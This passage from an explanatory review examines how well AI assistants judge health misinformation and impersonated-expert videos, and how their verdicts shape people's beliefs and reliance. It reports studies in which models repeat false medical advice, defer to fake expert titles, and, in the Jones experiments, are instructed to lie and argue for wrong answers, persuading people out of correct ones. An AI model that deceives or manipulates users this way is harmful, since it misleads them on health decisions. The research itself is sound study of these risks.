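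Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted false claims more often from the discharge notes than from social media. One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe their symptoms, and several models repeated this as ordinary guidance. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that these models' responses depend more on how a claim is written than on whether it is correct.

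The comparison between notes and Reddit doesn't quite isolate the effect of style, because the claims differed too. People have often rebutted common myths, and a model may have learned those rebuttals in training, but nobody would have rebutted a recommendation that the researchers had just made up. The false sentence in a discharge note may also be harder to notice simply because it sits among many true ones.

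Comparing different versions of each claim is a fairer test, because only the argument changes. Most of the faulty arguments made the models less likely to accept the claim, perhaps because they resemble misinformation that people criticise in the models' training data. Appeals to authority and slippery slope arguments, which warn that one step will lead to disaster, made the models more likely to accept it. An assistant might therefore be more likely to believe someone impersonating Dr Hale if the impersonator mentions that senior colleagues agree, but less likely if they use most other faulty arguments.

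Every prompt in the study contained misinformation, so the results don't show how often the models would object to correct recommendations.

Larger models in the study generally accepted fewer false claims, but they still accepted some. The study predates the leading models of late 2026, which might do better. However, ChatGPT, a leading company's product, changed its answer about bixonimania in March 2026.

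### Accuracy on ordinary questions

Tests of assistants' general accuracy give very different impressions. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* announces a study in *BMJ Open* in which chatbots did badly on health questions. The researchers used adversarial questions, which they acknowledge may have exaggerated how common problematic answers are. They attribute the failures partly to chatbots not looking anything up or weighing evidence by default. That describes older chatbots better than current assistants, many of which search the web and work through a problem before answering.

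The chatbots in NPR and NewsGuard's propaganda test did much better. The questions may explain much of the difference, since one set was designed to draw out bad answers and the other covered falsehoods that had already been exposed.

These results suggest that an assistant would probably be right about Dr Hale's supplement. The evidence that tablets lower blood pressure is plentiful and easy to find, and the claim about the supplement resembles many that doctors have rebutted. Assistants are more likely to go wrong when a claim is new, when few people have written about it, or when the false part is a small detail inside sound advice. A more careful faker could have Dr Hale recommend exercise, less salt and regular check-ups, and then add that patients can halve their dose after a month on the supplement.

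The man might ask the assistant for a scientific reference to back up its answer, but the references assistants give can be unreliable too. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models supplied references for biomedical passages. It distinguishes between inventing a paper, declining to name one, and naming a real paper with the wrong details. A reader can probably still find a real paper cited with the wrong date, but an invented paper can't support the assistant's answer.

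In an earlier audit of published papers, the same researchers had flagged thousands of references that seemed to be fabricated. These had plausible titles and authors, but their identifying codes led to unrelated papers. In one article about urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. An assistant that later reads such an article could treat those references as support, much as assistants may have treated the *Cureus* paper. Careless authors who use language models can add fabricated references by accident, so nobody would need to plant them.

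### Measuring authority bias

The hospital notes combined the expert's voice with medical content. To study the effect of an expert's title alone, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (*Who Endorsed It?*, 2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions from medicine, law and mathematics. They asked each question once on its own and eight more times with an added line saying that a certain person thought a particular option was correct. The eight versions covered four levels of expertise, each endorsing either a right or a wrong answer. The line gave no reasons, so only the person's title could make one endorsement more persuasive than another.

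Authority bias then shows up as a change in accuracy:

change in accuracy = accuracy with the endorsement − accuracy without it

The clearest results came from DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It answered 54.3% correctly without any endorsement. The table adds the reported changes to that figure.

| Who endorsed an answer | Accuracy if the endorsed answer was right | Accuracy if it was wrong |
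|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

A wrong endorsement from a first-year student lowered the model's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, while one from a board-certified physician lowered it by 35.6 points. The model kept its original answer on only 39% of questions after the physician's wrong endorsement, compared with 80% after the student's. It also became more confident overall, concentrating its probabilities on fewer options.

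When a first-year student endorsed the right answer, the model's accuracy fell by almost 13 points, although Mammen and colleagues describe the effect as close to zero. The model may have taken a beginner's choice as a reason to choose a different answer.

The pattern was less clear in other models. A physician's wrong endorsement lowered the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, by 22.5 points on the same questions, but lowered that of Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B by only 4.5. LLaMA had little accuracy to lose, since it scored 31.3% without help and guessing among four options would give 25%. Qwen-2.5-14B gained 18 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, more than when the student was right. Some of these changes may therefore come from the presence of the extra line rather than its content.

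All 11 models are small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and the oldest dates from 2023. Mammen and colleagues acknowledge that leading models may respond differently. They conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, but the support for this is weak because they took each answer directly from the probabilities the model assigned to the options, without having it write out its reasoning first. A reasoning model that worked through the question might detect the physician's error.

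Their second experiment suggests that an impostor may not need a title. They wrote correct answers to the same questions in styles ranging from a professor's to a schoolchild's, without saying who was speaking. They recorded the model's internal activity for each style and calculated the average difference between the professor's and the schoolchild's. When they subtracted this difference while a model was answering, a physician's wrong endorsement misled it less. The models therefore seem to represent expert-sounding prose and expert titles in overlapping ways, so a script that sounds like a cardiologist might sway them as the word "cardiologist" does.

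The evidence for this is preliminary. One of the example pairs that the researchers label as medicine is about how neural networks store information. Their published results show only that the subtraction helps when the physician is wrong. If it weakened correct endorsements equally, the model would also discount doctors who are right.

### When an expert's word should count

Much of the model's deference was sensible, although Mammen and colleagues treat it as a vulnerability. The DeepSeek model got only 54% of the questions right by itself. If physicians' endorsements were right 90% of the time, and the model's accuracy after right and wrong endorsements matched the table, it would score about 85% overall (0.9 × 92.4% + 0.1 × 18.7%). It would score 90% by always copying the physician, so by this measure it deferred slightly too little.

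On the same figures, endorsements help the model as long as more than 48% of them are right. If genuine physicians are right 90% of the time and impostors always endorse a wrong answer, endorsements from people who claim to be physicians do more harm than good once about 46% of those people are impostors.

A seller's impostor is different from one who always picks the wrong answer, because the seller wants Dr Hale to endorse the supplement whether or not it works. In the earlier example, a genuine cardiologist endorsed 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so her word multiplied the odds that a claim was true by four. If only a share g of apparent cardiologists are genuine and the rest endorse the claim regardless, the multiplier becomes

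[0.8g + (1 − g)] / [0.2g + (1 − g)]

The table applies it to a claim that nobody has studied, which starts at a 50% chance of being true, and to one that strong evidence contradicts, which starts at 1%.

| Apparent cardiologists who are genuine | Multiplier | Unstudied claim after the endorsement | Contradicted claim after the endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 80% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 2.9 | 75% | 2.9% |
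| 50% | 1.5 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 1.1 | 53% | 1.1% |

When an assistant already has strong evidence, even a genuine cardiologist's endorsement should barely change its answer. The man's question about replacing his tablets belongs in the last column. If the title alone persuaded an assistant to accept the supplement, that would clearly be authority bias, because the assistant would have let one weak piece of evidence outweigh many strong ones. Larger models may have accepted fewer false claims in the *Lancet Digital Health* study partly because a model that knows more medicine has less reason to defer.

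Expert titles matter most for claims that few people have examined, because the assistant has little other evidence. Even if only one apparent cardiologist in ten is fake, the multiplier for an endorsement falls by more than a quarter. When 20% are genuine, roughly the proportion in the Korean health videos, an endorsement provides almost no evidence. An assistant that sees only the title has to discount real cardiologists' endorsements by the same amount.

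An assistant can avoid this loss by checking whether the endorsement is genuine before giving it any weight. If the statement is on the hospital's own website, or in a paper the cardiologist is known to have written, g is close to 100% and the statement regains its full value. Looking up the name is not enough, because a clone uses a real cardiologist's name and record. An assistant that combined that record with the video's claim would give the seller an endorsement that the real doctor never gave.

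## What an assistant's verdict does to beliefs

Suppose the assistant correctly tells the man with high blood pressure that Dr Hale's video is fake and that the supplement cannot replace his tablets. He may still half believe the video, or accept the answer today and forget it by next month. He may also become warier of the next cardiologist he sees, who may be real. Psychologists have long studied corrections of false claims, but tests of AI verdicts are recent, and most use news headlines or conspiracy theories rather than videos of experts.

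### What corrections usually achieve

Researchers measure the effect of a correction in two ways. They can compare people who saw a false claim and then a correction with people who saw only the claim, which shows how much the correction helped. Or they can compare the corrected group with people who never saw the claim, which shows how much of the claim's influence remains. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

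Suppose people rate Dr Hale's claim from 0 to 100. Those who never saw her video rate the claim at 20, those who saw the video rate it at 60, and those who saw the video and then a correction rate it at 35. The correction lowered the rating by 25 points, but 15 points of the video's effect remained.

A widely cited 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin combined the two measures and concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science "were, on average, not successful". After they fixed some coding mistakes, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this figure pooled two different kinds of effect.

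Chan and Albarracin counted a correction's effect as positive and the false claim's remaining influence as negative. In the example, they would average +25 and −15 and get +5. The average is zero whenever a correction removes half of a false claim's influence, so we would expect a result near zero if corrections typically removed about half. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares the method to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five pounds the dieter failed to lose and concluding that the diet did nothing.

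When Simmons separated the two measures, corrections reduced belief by 0.48 standard deviations, and 0.39 of the false claims' influence persisted. He warned readers not to rely on either number because the underlying studies differ so much. Using a different statistical model, Chan and Albarracin (2025) put the correction effect at 0.39 standard deviations in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. At that effect size, about 65% of people who did not see a correction believed the false claim more strongly than the average person who saw one.

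The true effect may be smaller than 0.39, since Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers who study corrections leave their failures unpublished. They justified pooling the measures by noting that only 28% of the experiments reported both. An earlier meta-analysis, not limited to science, found correction effects of 1.14 to 1.33. Corrections of scientific misinformation therefore work, but probably less well than corrections on other subjects.

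Corrections also become less effective over time. In an experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, setting other factors aside, the correction explained 49% of the variation in how much people relied on false claims when they were tested immediately, and 7% after a delay. *You don't have to tell a story!* also reports weaker corrections after a delay, and attributes this to ordinary forgetting.

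The wording of a correction matters too. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* tested whether corrections worked better when they referred directly to the false information or offered another explanation of what had happened. Either feature was enough to make a correction work. People who read a vague correction with no alternative explanation relied on the false information as much as people who read no correction. "Any such video may be a deepfake" has neither feature, while "Someone took this professor's conference talk and replaced his words to sell a probiotic" has both.

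### An early test with ChatGPT

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested whether a language model's verdicts help people tell true news from false. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw only the headlines, some had to read ChatGPT's verdict under each one, some could click to see it, and some read fact checks written by people.

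The verdicts came from GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, without web search. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It called only three of the 20 true headlines true, called four false and was unsure about 13.

Having to read ChatGPT's verdicts did not improve people's discernment, measured as the share of true headlines they believed minus the share of false ones. Discernment fell by 4.5 percentage points compared with seeing no verdict, but the drop was not statistically significant. Human fact checks raised it by 18.1 points, mainly by confirming true headlines, which ChatGPT hardly ever did. Belief in true headlines rose by 15.6 points with the human fact checks. The comparison is imperfect because DeVerna and colleagues recruited the readers of the human fact checks a year after the others.

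ChatGPT made people's beliefs less accurate when it was wrong or unsure. Belief in true headlines it called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. The second result is based on only two headlines, so it may be specific to them.

When participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdict on a headline, they were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline it had correctly called false if they opened the verdict than if they did not. The verdict probably did not cause this, because participants chose which ones to open. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some had already made up their minds, opened the verdict for confirmation, and ignored it when it disagreed with them. People who send a link to an assistant also choose to see its verdict, so experiments that force people to read verdicts may overstate how much verdicts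 change minds in ordinary use.

### What a newer chatbot did

A more accurate chatbot had a much larger effect on beliefs. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans discuss eight political headlines with chatbots that ran on GPT-5.1 and searched the web. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after discussing it. The chatbot had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable.

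The researchers built two chatbots, one that used left-leaning news sources and reflected left-leaning views, and one that did the same on the right. Every participant used both in the first experiment and chose one in the second. The table gives the average change in trust on the five-point scale.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
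| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust in it about as much as a right verdict raised it. If people react the same way to videos, an assistant that calls a genuine cardiologist fake would lower trust in the cardiologist about as much as a correct confirmation would raise it. The assistant would have to be right about genuine videos more than half the time to avoid lowering trust in them on average.

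The break-even point is lower for false headlines. On the first experiment's figures, a chatbot that gives only true or false verdicts reduces average trust in false headlines if it is right at least 37% of the time. These chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, well above both thresholds. But in NewsGuard's test, ChatGPT recognised fewer than one in ten Sora videos without a logo. An assistant that judged nine in ten fakes to be real would raise average trust in them by about a third of a point.

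The false headlines came from fact-checking websites, which the chatbots had to consult where possible. The chatbots would lack this advantage with a new clone, which nobody would have fact-checked yet. The study may also overstate how much people's trust changed, because nobody rated the headlines a second time without using a chatbot. Some participants may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it.

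Uncertain answers raised belief in false headlines in the ChatGPT experiment, but in the other study, the newer chatbots' "unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in such headlines. The wording may explain the difference. When uncertain, ChatGPT often said that the story was possible but that it had no information, while the newer chatbots opened with a label that sounds like a warning. An assistant that can't tell whether Dr Hale's video is genuine might therefore raise or lower the man's trust in it, depending on how the answer is worded.

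Political differences between chatbot and user had little effect on trust in headlines. A study by He and colleagues found an effect only in its first experiment, and only for true headlines far from the participant's own politics. A chatbot that also seemed politically distant raised trust in those headlines less than one that seemed moderate. But when participants could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

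### Asking Grok on X

Many people have used an assistant in a similar way in public. On X, a user can reply to a post and tag Grok, which then answers in the same thread. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact checks to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. A September 2026 revision of the paper gives 1,555,275 requests. According to Indicator, which covered the research, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message Grok received in its first six months on the platform.

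Few people regularly ask an assistant for a verdict. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that 77% of users had called on Grok only once. Grok's replies mostly reached small audiences, so a verdict affects the person who asked much more than the thousands who saw the original post.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers. On 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with a fact-checker's 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's did so 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so no bot could have scored much higher. In the revised paper, which uses 188 posts, the gap is smaller, with 57.9% agreement for Grok 3 and 59.3% among the fact-checkers. Versions of Grok accessed through the API did better than the bot that people used on X.

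The bots also disagreed with each other. They gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts both had checked, and on 13.6% one called the post true and the other false. A user who asked both about the same video would often have to decide which to believe.

Renault and colleagues then tested the effect on beliefs with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew a verdict came from Grok, their response depended on their political party, but this did not happen with Perplexity. Users who asked Grok for fact checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both groups were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, which both bots rated inaccurate more often.

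He and colleagues found a much weaker political effect. One explanation is that their chatbots had no public reputation, while many Americans already have an opinion of Grok and its owner. If so, a verdict on a real doctor's video could persuade one viewer and put off another for reasons unrelated to the doctor.

### Why a conversation can change minds

The largest effects come from conversations in which an assistant answers a person's own reasons. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigate why their 2024 experiments worked so well. Participants in those experiments described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then discussed it with an AI that argued against them. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in the two experiments, compared with 0.39 for corrections of scientific misinformation, and the effect lasted at least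 two months.

The new study used the same procedure with 2,193 Americans and removed one possible cause at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after, starting at about 81 on average.

| What participants received | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| The original conversation | 10.9 |
| An AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Answers about half as long | 13.8 |
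| A warning that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| A conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| An AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| The original conversation | 14.6 |
| A single message written for that person | 11.8 |
| A conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing the facts was the only change that made a clear difference. Without them, the AI still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories and appeals to feeling and had about a third of the effect. The study could reliably detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points in the first experiment, so the other features may still matter a little. The instruction to avoid facts also removed sources and precise detail, so the study can't show which of these losses weakened the effect.

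The single message is the closest match to the man's situation, since he will probably ask once and read one answer. It kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. An assistant could use its one answer to address whatever convinced him, which a plain verdict of "false" would not do. For example, it could explain that the hospital Dr Hale named has no record of her.

Trust in AI had a modest effect. Each extra point of trust in AI technologies that participants reported on a seven-point scale added about two points to the fall in belief. People well below the average in trust still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than comparable people who had talked about something else. In another experiment that Costello and colleagues cite, people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much. These results suggest that people respond mostly to the evidence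 and only partly to its coming from a machine.

That is good for warranted trust, because people can believe an assistant for reasons that bear on the claim. But participants could seldom check the facts themselves, and a fluent assistant can supply false ones. He and his colleagues cite a preliminary study in which language models were as good at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it. The technique would also work for a seller's chatbot.

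Evidence may also matter more than conversation with the assistant. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), participants researched political topics with either a chatbot or a web search, and both groups' beliefs became more accurate by about the same amount. The chatbot's advantage is that it finds evidence for people who would not have searched.

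### Corrections that make people doubt true claims

A correction can reduce belief in a false claim but also reduce belief in true information. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues tested this with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong (*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, 2024). Participants saw a fact check, tips on spotting fake news, or news coverage of misinformation, while a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

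In the United States and Poland, almost every treatment lowered belief in both the false claims and the true ones. The results in Hong Kong were similar in direction but not statistically significant. The researchers also wrote a new version of each treatment that they hoped would not lower belief in true claims, for example by telling people that misinformation is less common than they might think. The new versions did no better.

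This looks like the hypothetical deepfake warning described earlier, which made a viewer reject more of everything. If belief in false claims fell further than belief in true ones, the treatments may also have helped people tell the two apart. When Hoes and colleagues questioned the American participants again a week later, the drops in misplaced and justified belief had both disappeared. But someone who sees a new warning every few days might not have time to recover.

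Adding doubt is a poor way to help people who are already too sceptical. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) combined 67 experimental articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Recordings may differ from news, since viewers in one of the deepfake experiments leaned slightly towards judging videos real.

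### How much of what people doubt is true

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, used Grok to find out how often people question accurate posts. They collected a 10% sample of fact-checking requests from January and February 2026 and kept those about original posts that were still online. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. With mixed verdicts and refusals included, Grok judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge 2.1%.

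The 51.4% is the share of posts that Grok called true, and Grok makes mistakes, so Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge 600 of the requests again. Where Perplexity reached a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's true verdicts and 80% of its false ones. Using Perplexity's verdicts instead would put the share of true posts at 50.2%. Some people tag Grok to mock a post's author, but leaving out requests that seemed insincere raised the share only to 53.2%. So about half seems a fair estimate of the share of true posts among those on X that Grok called true or false.

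Most requests were about whether a factual claim was true. About 5% of the answered requests were about whether an image, video or sound recording was authentic, and 4.6% were about whether somebody had said the words in a quotation. Scaled up from the 10% sample, these two groups come to around 29,000 requests in two months.

The share for authenticity is probably too low, because the researchers searched for requests with phrases such as "is this true" and "is this correct" but not "is this real", an obvious thing to ask about a suspicious video. The 51.4% also covers every kind of dispute, so it does not show how many of the doubted recordings were genuine.

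### Why genuine experts need confirmations

The main fact-checking systems rarely provide confirmation, which means telling people that a doubted claim or recording is genuine. In a collection of fact checks by 39 professional organisations, Wack and Warren found that only 8% had a verdict of true. Fact-checkers mostly choose to examine suspicious claims. Wisconsin Watch is an exception. It answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, and 74% of its checks in the collection confirmed the claim.

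X's Community Notes cannot display confirmations. Users write notes about posts and other users rate them, and X shows a note under the post if enough people with different views find it helpful. Users can also write notes saying that a post is not misleading, but X's rules and published code prevent those notes from appearing. Users wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the sample, and none appeared, although raters marked them helpful more often than notes that flagged a post as misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). X says it plans to make notes saying a post is not misleading eligible to appear.

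If commenters claim that a real cardiologist's video is AI-generated, the cardiologist can't rely on a Community Note to settle the matter. Grok could confirm that the video is genuine, and it usually answers within about a minute. On posts where a note did appear, it typically came 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. But few people see a Grok reply in the thread, while a note appears under the post for everyone.

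Assistants may also be leading people to contribute less to the notes. Indicator describes a working paper that found fewer people writing and rating notes in the three months after Grok's launch than expected from earlier trends. Renault and colleagues saw a similar fall but could not show that Grok caused it.

The invented viewer from the earlier example shows how much confirming genuine videos could matter. Before the warning, that viewer made 177 mistakes on 1,000 videos, 50 of which were fake. The viewer believed a fake in 25 of those mistakes and doubted a genuine doctor in the other 152. A service that only exposed fakes could therefore prevent at most 25 mistakes. Where most videos are fake, as among the Korean health videos, exposing fakes would prevent more mistakes than confirming real ones.

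Experiments suggest that confirming true headlines increases belief in them. Human fact checks raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points in the ChatGPT experiment. When He and colleagues' chatbots confirmed true headlines, trust in those headlines rose by about one point out of five. Wack and Warren cite a survey experiment in four countries in which people were also more willing to engage with fact checks framed as confirmations than as refutations.

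When He and colleagues' chatbots wrongly confirmed false headlines, people trusted the headlines more. Even a correct confirmation can mislead. If the man learned that Dr Hale's recording was authentic, he might take that as approval of her advice. Wack and Warren want platforms to test whether confirmations raise belief in accurate claims without also raising confidence in authentic but misleading material.

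### What happens to the impersonated expert's reputation

No study discussed here measures how far people trust an impersonated expert after learning that the video was fake. The closest result is from Hoes and colleagues, who asked about trust in several groups, including scientists. Most of the treatments lowered belief in true claims but left that trust unchanged. But they asked about scientists in general, and no treatment told participants that someone had impersonated a particular scientist.

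The experiment with cloned doctors suggested earlier could fill this gap if it also measured how much people trust the doctor who was cloned. The lasting damage to that trust could be close to zero, because people may stop blaming the doctor or even feel sympathy. It could also be large, because people often keep using information they know to be false.

The damage might depend on how well people knew the doctor beforehand. A patient who has met Taylor-Robinson can weigh the thermometer leg video against what else they know about him. Most people who watched it on TikTok had probably never heard of him. If they later learn only that the video was fake, they still won't know what he works on or whether his advice is good.

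## Whether people rely on assistants only when they are right

A wrong verdict from an assistant can change the beliefs of the man with high blood pressure about as much as a right one. How much he benefits from years of asking therefore depends on how often the assistant is right and whether he can tell when it is wrong. Psychologists were studying the same problem in people who work with automated machines long before anyone could ask a chatbot about a video.

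### Misuse and disuse

Reliance is how far a person's final judgement follows the assistant's answer. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described two ways people's use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on a machine too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it. Disuse is neglecting a machine that could help. False alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rarely the danger occurs.

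An assistant that checks videos could have the same problem. When fakes are rare, most of the videos it flags can be genuine even if it is fairly accurate, and a user who notices this might start ignoring all its warnings.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) linked misuse and disuse of machines, meaning relying on them too much or too little, to users' feelings about them, including trust. It also noted that people can react to computers much as they react to other people. Later research found that people make both mistakes with computer advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites work on algorithm aversion, in which people trust a computer less than they should, for instance after seeing it make a mistake, and on algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer a computer's judgement to a person's.

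### How researchers measure reliance

Much of this research uses the judge-advisor method, in which one person, the judge, receives advice and decides what to do with it. Often the judge answers alone first and can then change the answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The switch fraction is how often people replace their first answer with the advice. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between it and their first answer. If the man thinks there is a 70% chance that Dr Hale's video is genuine, the assistant says 10%, and he settles on 40%, he has moved 30 of the 60 points, a weight of 0.5.

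Counting how often people agree with the assistant is simpler but can mislead, because someone who had already decided the video was fake would agree without relying on the assistant. Agreement also doesn't show whether the advice was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, therefore uses a stricter standard, under which people must tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

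A formula shows what a person gains or loses by taking advice. Let p be the user's accuracy alone and q the assistant's accuracy. R₁ is the chance that a user who is wrong switches to correct advice, and R₀ is the chance that a user who is right switches to wrong advice. The user's final accuracy is

A = p + q(1 − p)R₁ − (1 − q)pR₀

The second term counts the mistakes the assistant corrects, and the third counts the right answers it talks the user out of. The formula is rearranged from one in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). It assumes that only two answers are possible, that the user and the assistant make errors independently, and that users keep their answer when the assistant agrees with them.

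Suppose a user is right 60% of the time alone, switches to correct advice 70% of the time and switches to wrong advice 40% of the time. With an assistant that is right 80% of the time,

A = 0.6 + (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7) − (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.776

With an assistant that is right 20% of the time,

A = 0.6 + (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7) − (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.464

This user gains almost 18 points with the good assistant and loses almost 14 with the bad one. Both could easily happen to the same person, since one assistant may do well on questions about blood pressure and badly on unmarked AI videos.

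The user is as accurate with the assistant as without it when the assistant is right about 46% of the time. Someone who switched equally often to right and wrong advice would benefit only if the assistant were right more than 60% of the time, which is the user's own accuracy. Selective users can therefore benefit from an assistant that is somewhat less accurate than they are.

The independence assumption is doubtful for fakes, because a video good enough to fool the man may also fool the assistant. If both were wrong on 15% of questions, instead of the 8% that independence implies, the good assistant would raise his accuracy to 75.5%. The difference is small, but on those 15% of questions the assistant would confirm his mistake.

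Berger and colleagues estimated the two switching rates from ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and judging headlines. When people disagreed with the AI's advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time if it was correct and resisted it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Because the AI was right on 77% of cases overall, people lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice than they gained by ignoring bad advice. Most of these AI systems gave only a prediction, sometimes with a confidence level, and did not argue for it as a chatbot can.

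### Four experiments on learning whom to trust

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn how far to rely on an AI that argues. Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when somebody moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). Participants got only about half right.

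They then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each. The advisor was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. The model built up a track record over the first four conversations. A helpful model always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then switched to its answer.

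| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

The first experiment used 123 psychology students and ended with a question they had felt very unsure about. Feedback made them rely less on the unhelpful model, but 61% still followed it after seeing it be wrong four times in a row. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. The conversations did not make them more accurate on the last question, which 51% answered correctly before and 47% afterwards.

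In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the model's record didn't affect how often they switched, even though they rated the helpful model as wrong less often than the others.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback. It also made persuasion harder by ending with the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). There, the model always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the helpful model persuaded 67% of participants and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded 48% and the helpful one 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

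The 67% is less reassuring than it looks. Participants had learned that the model was reliable, as it was in the first four conversations, but it then persuaded two-thirds of them to abandon a correct answer. They had learned about the model's record from feedback, but not how to recognise an error, so its good record made its first mistake more harmful. An assistant that has answered the man's health questions well for a year might be very persuasive when it wrongly vouches for Dr Hale.

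Some participants in the third experiment got only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. This message persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% for a conversation, so the model's arguments accounted for much of its influence.

In the fourth experiment, 386 American adults recruited online were advised by either GPT-5 or another participant with the same instructions, and everyone got feedback. People ended up with the advisor's answer 83% of the time when the advisor was the AI and 65% when it was a person. The gap was there from the first conversation, before anyone had seen a track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these models and lose it when they see them fail, which would explain why people who never see the failures keep trusting them.

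The experiments partly support the hope that true claims are easier to defend. Across all four, the AI's advantage when arguing for the truth was about 17 percentage points with participants who were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about one point with those who were 50% confident. People mostly ask an assistant when they are unsure, so they may get little of this protection. Participants who disliked effortful thinking were easier to persuade, while those who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade.

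These results probably overstate how badly people would do with an ordinary assistant. Developers don't normally tell assistants to argue for false answers, and an honest assistant can admit doubt. The questions were puzzles with surprising answers, nobody earned money for being right, and the experiments lasted five short conversations. Three of the four experiments used students at one American university. The fourth used a wider group but gave everyone feedback, so the finding that people don't adjust without feedback comes only from students.

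### How persuasive assistants raise the stakes

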